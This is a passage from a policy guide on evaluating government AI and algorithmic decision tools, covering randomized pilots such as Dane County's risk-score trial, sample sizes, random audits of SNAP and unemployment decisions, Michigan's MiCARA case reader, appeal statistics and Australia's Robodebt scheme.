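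| Released, committed a new crime (error) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well (error) | Unknown | Unknown | −10 |
| Cash bail, would have committed a new crime | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |

Errors fall by 30 per 1,000 hearings, or three percentage points, although nobody can say what the error rate was to begin with. As a formula, the change in the error rate equals the change in releases that ended in crime minus the change in releases that ended well. (Readers who check the derivation in the journal will find one line with its sign reversed, so that needless bail seems to rise along with good releases. The theorem just below that line has the correct sign.)

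The argument holds only if defendants do not know whether the judge had the score, because knowing might change their behaviour directly. It also requires that the score in one case not affect the judge's decision in the next, which is why the analysis covered only first arrests.

In Dane County the score made no significant difference to the total error rate or to either kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendation. No hearing worked that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. The score alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in releases followed by crime was generally not significant. The judge's decisions were better than the score's if one needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a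 new crime. At lower weights the data don't show which is better. An earlier version of the analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), also looked at missed court dates and violent crime, and found a significantly higher total error rate for the score alone. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

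Danser, Greiner and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). They found that 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge did not, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either. Their best guess is that the score separated high risks from low ones poorly, and that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. The score did no measurable harm, but a county that adopted it without a trial could have kept believing that it helped.

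Without waiting for these results, the county made the score available in all hearings for people in custody from 3 January 2020, as the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) announced. The final report came four years later. A pilot plan should therefore specify what happens between the last test case and the final results, since it is easiest for an institution to keep using a tool it already has.

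If an agency adopted a tool without a trial, investigators may still find a usable comparison. Some earlier studies of risk scores compared cases just above and just below a score's threshold, or compared places that adopted a tool at different times. These methods need stronger assumptions than random assignment does, because the places that adopt a tool first may differ from the rest.

### How many cases a pilot needs

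A pilot that is too small will usually find "no significant difference" whether or not the system does harm. Two conventions set the minimum size. *Significance* of 5% means that a system with no effect has a 5% chance of seeming to have one. *Power* of 80% means that a real effect of the stated size has an 80% chance of showing up. To compare two percentages p₁ and p₂, each group (or *arm*) then needs about

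n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| What the agency wants to detect | Calculation | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right rises from 50% to 55% | 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05² | About 1,560 |
| Share of honest claimants wrongly flagged rises from 3% to 4% | 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.01² | About 5,300 |

The two rows count different things. The 1,560 are flagged claims, and a tool that flags 6.5% of claims, like the hypothetical one described earlier, must process 24,000 claims to produce that many. The 5,300 are honest claims, and since nearly all claims are honest, about 5,400 claims per arm are enough. An agency can therefore often detect a rise in wrongful accusations well before it can tell whether the tool has become better at finding fraud. Halving the difference that the agency wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases it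 needs.

With a lottery, Amsterdam would have had about 800 applications in each arm. If caseworkers flagged 7% of theirs, the city could have detected a rise to 11% and confirmed that the model was causing more investigations. But 7% of 800 is only 56 investigations, so the share that found a problem would have had to rise from 50% to 75% for the city to detect it reliably. Another 12 months at the same pace would have cut the detectable rise to 13 percentage points. The manager was right that the pilot needed longer, but without a control group the extra year would not have answered the main question.

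The evidence of reversed bias is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a relative gap of 22%. A model that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that wide by chance, in either direction, in about one in six pilots. The same relative gap would be stronger evidence if wrongful flags were more common than 10%. Stopping was still defensible, because the city had promised a fair system and could not show that it had one.

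Assigning whole offices by lottery takes more cases than assigning individual cases, because clients of the same office tend to resemble each other. The required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per office and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between offices. With 100 cases per office and a ρ of only 0.02, the requirement almost triples, from 1,560 cases per arm to about 4,650, which takes 47 offices per arm. A county with four offices can't run such a trial alone, but it can assign individual cases by lottery or join with other counties.

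A trial the size of Dane County's, with perhaps 4,700 cases in all, would usually detect a fall in the rate of new crime from 27% to about 23.5%, but it could easily miss a fall to 26%.

### Trials of generative AI

A chatbot that helps with many different tasks is harder to pilot because it may improve performance on some and worsen it on others. The Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates the country's financial firms, ran a controlled trial with 143 of its staff, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The researchers registered their plan in advance, gave every participant a first test without AI, and then randomly assigned access to a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants chose between answering questions about insurers' published reports and analysing a large insurance dataset. The graders did not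 know who had used AI.

| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 (17% better) |
| Documents | Time taken | 50 minutes | 33 minutes (34% faster) |
| Data analysis | Score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 (12% worse) |
| Data analysis | Time taken | | No significant difference |

A trial of the documents task alone would have supported giving the tool to everyone, including the analysts whose work it made worse. The average for that task also doesn't show that people with the tool did well when the answer lay in one section of a report, and worse when they had to gather it from across the document. Those who had done poorly on the first test gained the most.

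The documents result is less solid than it first appears. The headline gain of 0.32 points shrank to 0.23 after adjustment for the first test and participants' backgrounds, and participants timed themselves. They were volunteers working on exercises, so the trial can't measure how the public is affected when regulators use such a tool on live cases. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. Results like this apply to a particular version, so an agency that changes the model needs at least a shorter repeat of the trial.

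*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in working courts, which randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts into three arms. Some received an assistant called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, some received AI access with general training on technology and law, and the rest received only the general training. This design separated the effect of the tool from the effect of learning to use it, and judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt it. *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the tool and appropriate training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. The finding on quality needs the closest examination, because a court with a backlog of millions of cases will notice extra rulings at once but has no comparable count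 of wrong ones.

Many government trials of AI have no control group of this kind. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency oversaw a trial of Microsoft's Copilot in the first half of 2024 with more than 5,765 licences, and agencies nominated the staff to receive them. Nominated staff may well be keener on new software than their colleagues, so their results are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had Copilot. The Irish trial had about a fortieth as many participants but provides stronger evidence about cause and effect.

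### Is it fair to draw lots?

People in the same situation have a claim to the same treatment from the state, and assigning them by lottery seems to deliberately violate that claim. They also cannot go elsewhere if they object to being in an experiment. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, raised a broader objection in March 2022, before the live pilot. It wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens" and called the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

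Before a trial, officials don't know which group will be better off, which weakens the objection to lotteries. Putting everyone through an untested system at once, as Michigan did with MiDAS, is also an experiment, but it exposes more people and provides no way to learn from the results. Most rollouts already treat people unequally because some offices get a new system before others, and a lottery only replaces a manager's choice of who goes first.

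Agencies can also choose what the lottery decides. In Dane County it decided whether the judge saw an extra document, and every defendant still had a hearing before the same judge under the same law. A lottery like this is much easier to justify than one that decides who loses a benefit. If a tool can impose penalties by itself, the agency should keep it in shadow mode until the evidence is strong, and then test it as advice to an official.

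None of this fully answers the Participation Council, which objected to using the tool on welfare applicants at all. A trial can measure how many people a system wrongly flags, but it is a political question whether catching a few more incorrect applications is worth that many intrusive investigations. Amsterdam's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

Asking for consent helps, but the agency should do it before randomly assigning people to groups. If people can withdraw after they learn which group they are in, those who expect the system to catch them will leave, and the groups will no longer be comparable. When consent comes first, the results apply to the kind of people who agree to take part, who in a fraud pilot are probably more honest than average.

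### The exemption for pilots in US federal agencies

OMB's M-25-21 exempts pilots from the seven minimum practices for high-impact AI if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

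The exemption is reasonable because an agency cannot report how a system performs in the real world before trying it there, and some agencies would skip trials altogether if every small one required the full set of safeguards. But the memo sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot, and it does not require a control group, a measure of success or a published result. OMB's inventory guidance requires agencies to list their pilots, but defines a pilot only as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity".

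The exemption also lets an agency delay its impact assessment until just before full deployment. This assessment, one of the seven practices, weighs a system's expected benefit against the agency's existing processes. It would be easiest to do during the pilot, while the existing process is still running and can supply a control group. If the agency waits, it may have nothing left to compare the system with, as happened in Amsterdam.

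A system can stay labelled a pilot for a long time. US immigration enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" after it had been in operation for months. An investigator who finds a high-impact use under that label should ask for the certification, the end date, the number of people affected so far and the plan the agency wrote before the first case. A system that handles every case of its kind, has no end date and has no control group is already in full use, and the agency should apply the seven practices to it.

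## Checking a random sample of decisions after rollout

After rollout the vendor may update the model, staff may grow careless with it, and there may be no control group left. An agency can still measure errors if it regularly draws finished decisions at random and has people redo them. Unlike appeals, a random sample includes clients who would never complain.

### The procedure

Someone outside the programme draws the sample, so that its managers cannot leave out awkward cases. The sample is drawn from all decisions in which the system played a part, including those where it flagged nothing. Reviewers who do not answer to the programme's managers decide each case afresh from the original evidence, for example by reading the pay slips and phoning the employer. They record their answers before seeing the AI's output or the official decision. The agency compares their answers with both and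 uses its logs to trace each mistake to the software or to the official. It then publishes the rates of false positives and false negatives for each type of decision and each group of clients.

Flags are usually rare, so it helps to sample flagged decisions more heavily. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 650 of 10,000 claims, 490 of them wrongly, and missed 40 frauds among the rest. A plain random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 65 flagged ones. The agency would learn more from 300 flagged claims and 700 unflagged ones, provided it weights the results by each group's share of all claims.

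| | Claims checked | Errors found, on average | Scaled up to all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 226 false flags | 226 ÷ 300 × 650 = 490 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 3 missed frauds | 3 ÷ 700 × 9,350 = 40 |

Without the scaling, 229 errors in 1,000 checks would suggest an error rate of 22.9%, but the real rate is 5.3%. An auditor who checked only flagged claims would find no missed fraud. Even 700 checks give only a rough estimate of missed fraud, because finding three cases is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 8 to 117 among all the claims.

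### How many checks are enough

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks find at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True error rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Michigan's reviewers eventually reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and that nobody had appealed. Checking two of those findings at random would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of finding at least one error. One error is weak evidence because every system makes some, but checking ten findings would probably have given strong evidence of a serious problem. There was a 95% chance that at least seven of the ten would be wrong, whereas a system with a 20% error rate would get seven or more wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. Michigan could have learned this within weeks of switching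 MiDAS on if reviewers had asked whether each claimant meant to deceive, not just whether the agency had overpaid.

If a random sample of n decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 300 checks with no errors, for example, the error rate is probably below 1%, but a system that decides 500,000 cases a year could still be getting nearly 5,000 of them wrong.

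To estimate an error rate p within a margin of d, an agency needs about 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² checks. For a rate near 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 460. Those 460 checks are about as informative for ten million decisions as for ten thousand. But a group that makes up a tenth of the caseload would supply only about 46 of them, so the margin for that group would be about six points. An agency that wants to know whether the system treats a small group worse has to draw extra cases from that group.

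### How US food aid does it

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, has one of the most thorough checks of this kind. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) describes how it works. Every month each state draws one random sample of households that receive benefits and another of households that it refused, suspended or cut off. State reviewers re-examine the cases, and federal reviewers then repeat some of the reviews. In the fiscal year ending September 2023, states completed 45,909 reviews of paid cases, and federal reviewers repeated 17,311 of them.

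Reviewers can investigate a case much more thoroughly than the caseworker who made the original decision. They may interview the household again and contact its employer and landlord, according to Plata-Nino's (2026) testimony to Congress, *Food Insecurity, SNAP Program Integrity, and the Need for Evidence-Based Oversight*. They may also use data that caseworkers lack, so they record some errors that no caseworker could have avoided.

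The two samples produce two very different rates.

| | Payments | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Paying too much or too little, apart from small amounts (below $54 in 2023) | A wrong refusal, suspension or termination, or a breach of federal procedure in making one |
| Unit | Share of benefit dollars | Share of cases |
| National rate, 2023 | 11.68% | 44.52% |
| Michigan's rate, 2023 | 10.72% | 51.27% |

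The refusal rate doesn't show how many eligible families went without food aid, because it includes correct refusals that broke a procedural rule. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, nonetheless reads a rate above 50% as meaning that a state wrongfully turned away more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. The rate also misses some eligible families. FRAC notes that if an applicant cannot get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper refusal for failure to complete the interview. An agency that samples refusals should therefore separately publish the share of refused people who were in fact eligible.

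The federal re-review matters because states tend to judge themselves leniently. It raised New Jersey's payment error rate from 29.1% to 35.7%, and Idaho's refusal error rate from 6.8% to 16.5%. The checks have also failed outright, and USDA published no national payment error rate for 2015 or 2016 after a nationwide review of how states ran their quality control. Between 2014 and 2017, when publication resumed, Florida's rate rose from 0.42% to 6.42% and Texas's from 0.63% to 4.13%. Jumps that large suggest that the earlier figures were too low, though payments may really have become less accurate.

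A change of definition can also change the rate. The national rate rose from 7.36% in 2019 to 11.54% in 2022. Plata-Nino attributes part of the rise to staff losses and other effects of the pandemic, and part to a new rule requiring reviewers to treat a household as ineligible immediately if a reporting form is missing or incomplete. Before then, they could look for other evidence that the payment was right. If an agency introduces an AI system in the same year as such a change, it should score a sample of cases under the old and new definitions.

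### Unemployment benefits and taxes

States run a similar check, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, on unemployment benefits. State staff reinvestigate random samples of payments and denied claims, with separate samples for different grounds of denial. The U.S. Department of Labor puts Michigan's improper payment rate at 20.70% for July 2021 to June 2024, about twice the 10% that federal rules allow. That figure covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials.

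Michigan was already doing this sampling during the MiDAS years. Its payment sample checks whether the state paid the right amount for a particular week, so it could not show that fraud findings about old claims were false. An agency has to sample each kind of decision that can harm someone, including accusations and penalties.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random through its National Research Program. These audits show how much tax goes unpaid on returns that look normal, which the IRS cannot learn from its other audits because most of those target returns that look suspicious. The IRS also uses the random audits to update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits. Random audits are one way to avoid the selective labels problem that affected Amsterdam's training data.

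Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. Michigan warns households in its food-aid sample that their case may be closed if they do not cooperate, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews*. An agency can reduce the burden by starting with evidence it already holds and contacting people only when that evidence is inconclusive. It should also include refusals to cooperate in its published figures. In 2023 Michigan failed to complete reviews of 149 of the 1,099 paid cases it should have checked, and nobody knows whether those had more errors than the rest.

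### Only payment errors cost states money

The 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, gives states a much stronger reason to lower one of the two SNAP rates, the payment error rate. The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits, but from fiscal year 2028 states will pay a share that depends on that rate, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
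|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

(States with a rate above 13.32% get a temporary exemption, so in 2028 a state at 14% could pay nothing while a state at 10% pays the full 15%.)

These sums are far larger than the old fines. The biggest fine for 2023 was Pennsylvania's, at $39.5 million, while Michigan's share of benefit costs could be $321 million or more, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan’s SNAP administration costs to jump $94 million* (2026).

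Wrongful refusals carry no comparable penalty. Payment error rates are the only measure of SNAP performance on which a state can lose money for a poor result, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. A state whose refusal error rate is above the national average must write a plan to correct it. USDA used to pay bonuses for good performance, including low refusal error rates, but FRAC notes that Congress abolished them in 2018.

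Chance plays a large part in how much each state pays. McClallen (2026) reports in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* that Michigan's rate for fiscal year 2025 was 9.89%. The standard error of the state's official rate was 0.98 percentage points in 2023. If it is still similar, the true rate for 2025 could be anywhere from about 8% to 12%. Michigan issued $2.9 billion of benefits in 2023, and on that amount, paying a 15% share instead of 10% would add about $145 million a year. The new cut-offs, as Brookings describes them, make no allowance for sampling error, whereas the older fines applied only when a state had very probably exceeded the limit two years in a row.

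### How a tool tuned to this rate would drift towards refusal

Suppose a state trains an AI tool to reduce its payment error rate. The state has issued I dollars, E of them in error, so its rate is E ÷ I. Now it refuses a household that would have received B dollars and that has a probability q of being ineligible. On average, the rate becomes

(E − qB) ÷ (I − B)

which is lower than before whenever q is greater than E ÷ I. A state with an error rate of 10% therefore improves its figure by refusing any household with more than a 10% chance of being ineligible, even though nearly nine in ten households just above that line qualify for help. And as the rate falls, so does the level of doubt at which another refusal improves it. A tool that gave equal weight to both kinds of error would refuse only households that were more likely than not to be ineligible.

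In a hypothetical caseload of 1,000 households with equal benefits, 5% of the 800 with steady incomes are ineligible, as are 30% of the 200 with irregular wages.

| | Pay all 1,000 | Refuse the 200 with irregular wages |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible households paid | 100 | 40 |
| Eligible households refused | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 100 | 180 |
| Official payment error rate | 10% | 5% |
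| State's share of benefit costs | 15% | None |

The state makes 80 more mistakes and no longer has to pay anything towards benefits. The tool could predict payment errors very well and still produce this result, because the target is wrong.

This can happen without anyone ordering refusals. A flag may prompt a caseworker to ask for more documents. Some eligible people will fail to produce them in time, and the state will close their cases. The burden would fall mainly on households whose benefits are hard to calculate. In Michigan, married couples with children received 15% of benefits in 2023 but accounted for 24% of the error dollars, and about two thirds of the state's error dollars involved income.

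The payment error rate also gives states some reason to pay families correctly. Underpayments count towards the rate, so a state gains when its tool finds families who are getting too little, although overpayments made up more than four fifths of Michigan's rate in 2023. A tool can also lower the rate honestly by correcting payment amounts, and there is plenty of scope for this because the agency's own mistakes caused 66% of Michigan's error dollars. The rate cannot show whether a state uses its tool to correct amounts or to turn people away.

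### Michigan's AI case reader

Michigan's AI case reader, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules. The State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* lists case reads before approval among the steps the state is taking to lower its payment error rate.

David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that he said the tool had caught more than $150,000 of "potential payment errors" in about 1,500 case reads. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* ties that sum to all 17,500 reviews. The tool found about $100 per case if the first account is right and less than $9 if the second is. Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors were real.

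Blake reports that state officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. In July the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan requested records on the tool, including evidence that it works and information on whether it makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on those from people whose first language is not English.

Knezek also told the senators that the tool could focus on cases most likely to contain a payment error, and then that it could target those "most likely for fraud", Michigan Advance reported. These are different targets. According to Michigan's website, most payment errors are unintentional. After MiDAS, the new tool's written objective should rule out treating a discrepancy as fraud.

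Other states publish similarly one-sided results. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that ranks cases by risk. SAS reported that the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays, but Blake's article gives no measurement to support this. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems states are buying "untested".

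Caseload size will not show whether MiCARA turns eligible people away. About 167,000 people in Michigan have left SNAP since the summer of 2025, but Rahman (2026), in *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer*, attributes this to new work requirements and paperwork. A drop that large would hide any effect of the tool.

Michigan could get a much better answer from reviews it already does. It samples both paid and refused cases at random, so reviewers would only need to record, after deciding each case, whether MiCARA had flagged it and why. The state could then publish the share of flags that were wrong and the share of refused households that were eligible, separately for flagged and unflagged cases. Flagged cases are probably harder to decide, so it would take a controlled trial to show that MiCARA caused a higher error rate among them.

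### Reviewers who follow the AI

A sample will understate the AI's error rate if reviewers copy its answers. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers who see its output accept half of those mistakes, the agency will publish an error rate of 5%. The Dane County trial showed that a recommendation can shift even a judge's decisions, and a reviewer with a long queue of files has more reason to go along with one. The agency can test for this by showing the output to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. If that half finds fewer errors, the output is influencing them.

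If software also prepared the file, reviewers need to check the original documents even when the recommendation is hidden. Michigan's health department uses a tool that scans pay stubs and enters the figures. If the tool misreads a wage, a reviewer who works only from the entered figure will repeat the mistake.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a system errs in 1% of cases and reviewers wrongly dispute 3% of its correct decisions, the measured error rate will be about 4%. If a second reviewer independently decides some of the cases, the agency can see how often reviewers disagree, and a third can settle the disputed cases before the agency publishes anything.

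### Results that come too late

USDA released the payment error rates for fiscal year 2025 on 24 June 2026, almost 21 months after that year began. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, pointed out that the rates mostly reflect how states worked before H.R. 1. The year ended before MiCARA's first reported reviews, so Michigan's 9.89% rate can't be used to judge the tool. If USDA keeps the same timetable, the first official rate that covers any of MiCARA's work will appear in mid-2027, about a year and a half after the tool started. Detailed figures take longer. USDA's breakdown of the 2023 errors by cause and household type is dated September 2025.

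An agency can use monthly reviews to notice a problem before the final annual error rate is available. Michigan completes about 80 reviews of paid cases a month. Suppose an agency works at that pace, normally finds errors in 10% of cases, and investigates whenever a month's reviews find 14 or more cases with errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every three years. If a faulty update doubled the error rate to 20%, there would be a 75% chance of triggering an investigation in the first full month and a 94% chance within two. The agency would need to finish each month's reviews promptly and write the threshold into its stop rule beforehand.

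## Using complaints and appeals, in agencies and in the courts

Complaints and appeals cost an agency much less to collect than random samples. They start to arrive soon after the first refusal letters, while random samples take months to produce results. People who complain or appeal can also explain what went wrong, which an error rate doesn't show. But complaints and appeals come only from people who noticed an error, minded it and knew how to object.

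The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two approaches *police patrols* and *fire alarms*. On a patrol, overseers look for trouble by examining an agency's work themselves, for example by reviewing a random sample of it. With an alarm, they give affected people and interest groups a way to report trouble, such as an appeal, and step in when somebody uses it. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress is not neglecting its duty when it relies on alarms, because they require fewer resources and point to actual problems.

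### Why complaints show one kind of error

People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone complains when it wrongly grants a request. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyzes how this affects the officials who make the decisions.

In his model, an official decides whether to grant a benefit, and her judgement is right with probability q. The applicant knows whether he qualifies but wants the benefit either way, so he complains only if she wrongly refuses him. Her superior investigates some cases, always finds the truth, and penalises her for mistakes.

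Suppose she is right 90% of the time and believes that an applicant should be refused. If she refuses him, there is a 10% chance that she is wrong, and he will then complain. If she approves him against her own judgement, there is a 90% chance that she is wrong, but nobody will complain, and only a check on approved cases can catch her. She will refuse honestly only if

(1 − q) × share of complaints investigated ≤ q × share of approvals investigated

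If the agency investigates every complaint, it must therefore check at least 11% of approvals (0.1 ÷ 0.9). In Prendergast's main example, where the cost of checking rises with the square of the share checked, the errors among approvals would justify checking only 10% of them. That is too few to stop officials from giving in and approving people they believe to be ineligible.

The agency's best response is to check more approvals than the errors in them justify and to ignore some valid complaints. The less reliable its officials are, the more reason it has to ignore valid complaints. It ignores only about 1% of complaints when officials are right 90% of the time, but about 30% when they are right just over half the time.

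This is a theory, and Prendergast supports it mainly with anecdotes, such as press reports that American tax auditors became timid after Congress tightened its oversight of them. But it clearly applies to AI, because the people who adjust the software may fear complaints. A team told to reduce complaints could make its tool approve more claims, including bad ones. The food-aid payment error rate creates the opposite pressure, towards refusal. An agency that relies on only one of these measures will push its tool towards one kind of error.

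An agency's political overseers can face the same problem. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, examined how lopsided information from outside an agency leads to lopsided political control of it. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that client feedback can make matters worse when clients want something other than what the agency should provide, so restricting complaints may be efficient.

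That would be a dangerous conclusion for a benefits agency to draw. The model assumes that complaining is so easy that every wrongly refused applicant does it. In Michigan, only about 7% of the MiDAS fraud cases reached a judge. An agency like that doesn't hear about wrongful grants and misses most of its wrongful refusals too.

### What appeal figures can show

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 5% of the people it wrongly refused (100 appeals) and 1% of the 8,000 it rightly refused (80 appeals). If the tribunal decides every case correctly, it overturns 100 of the 180 decisions. The agency's *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that the tribunal overturns, is then 56%.

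The true error rate is 20%, but neither figure shows this. If the agency points out that fewer than 2% of refusals led to an appeal, it will seem nearly faultless. If a newspaper reports that most appeals succeed, readers may conclude that most refusals are wrong. Very different error rates can produce exactly the same figures:

| Wrong refusals out of 10,000 | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Appeals | Reversals |
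|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 20% | 0.84% | 180 | 100 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 5% | 1% | 180 | 100 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 2% | 1.6% | 180 | 100 |

The general relationship is

reversed ÷ upheld = (wrong refusals ÷ right refusals) × (appeal rate of the wrongly refused ÷ appeal rate of the rightly refused)

In the example, 100 ÷ 80 = (2,000 ÷ 8,000) × (5% ÷ 1%). The agency knows only the left-hand side, the ratio of reversed to upheld refusals among those appealed. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if people wrongly refused and people rightly refused are equally likely to appeal, and there is seldom reason to expect that. The reversals show that at least 100 refusals were wrong, but only a random sample of all refusals can show how many more were.

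Michigan's appeal figures happened to point the right way, but it took the later review of cases that nobody had appealed to establish this.

Appeals are more useful for detecting change. The next table starts from the same agency and changes one or two things at a time.

| What changes | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 100 | 56% |
| Wrong refusals double, to 4,000 of the 10,000 | 260 | 200 | 77% |
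| Everyone becomes twice as likely to appeal | 360 | 200 | 56% |
| Wrong refusals double, and everyone becomes half as likely to appeal | 130 | 100 | 77% |

In the last row, appeals fall by more than a quarter while errors double. This could happen if an agency introduced a faulty system and moved its notices to an online account that few people check. A manager who watched only the number of appeals would think things had improved. The reversal rate would reveal the problem, because it does not change when everyone becomes more or less likely to appeal.

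Chance alone would usually keep the number of appeals between about 154 and 206 per 10,000 refusals, and the reversal rate between 48% and 63%. A figure outside those ranges is a reason to look for a cause. That cause may be something other than the software, such as a new legal aid office or a court's reinterpretation of the law.

Some faults change neither the number of appeals nor the number of reversals. If an update wrongly refuses another 2,000 people and none of them appeals, the tribunal still receives 180 appeals and reverses 100. The only sign is the rise in refusals from 10,000 to 12,000, so the agency should track refusals too.

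Reversals also arrive late. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that Australia's main federal tribunal took a median of 16 weeks to resolve cases about decisions by Services Australia, the welfare agency, and 127 weeks for those about decisions by the immigration department. An agency should therefore group reversals by the date of the original decision. Otherwise it may blame a new system for the old one's mistakes, or the reverse. New appeals give an earlier warning because the agency can count them on the day they arrive.

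### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people appealed and a tribunal found the fault early, but the government kept the scheme running for years. Although Robodebt applied a fixed rule, not a trained model, an agency could ignore rulings about an AI system in the same way.

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their earnings. The government took a person's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). As with MiDAS, this made people who had worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest seem to have hidden income.

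According to Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the government under Robodebt assumed that anyone who did not respond, or whose explanation it found unsatisfactory, had been overpaid. The recipient had to prove otherwise. The government added a 10% "recovery fee" and could send in debt collectors or seize tax refunds. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer reviewed the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for details.

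The law did not allow this use of averaging, except as a last resort in very rare circumstances. In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers had warned that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it, according to figures from the later Royal Commission cited by Kyrou, a judge who headed the tribunal when he gave this account. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* adds that, according to the Commission, the 114 decisions did not consider the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful. The scheme affected about 450,000 people, so there was roughly one ruling of either kind for every 800 of them.

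In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. That ruling should have been enough to stop the department from using averaging to raise debts, but Carney ruled the same way four more times that year.

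The department did not appeal against any of the adverse first-tier rulings, but it also did not follow their reasoning in other cases or tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling when the same question came up again. It justified continuing by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging.

This suited the department because first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. When the department lost a case, it lost only that debt. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, and a loss there could have ended the scheme. In May 2018 the department received an internal recommendation not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". An agency in this position can lose hundreds of cases without having to change its system.

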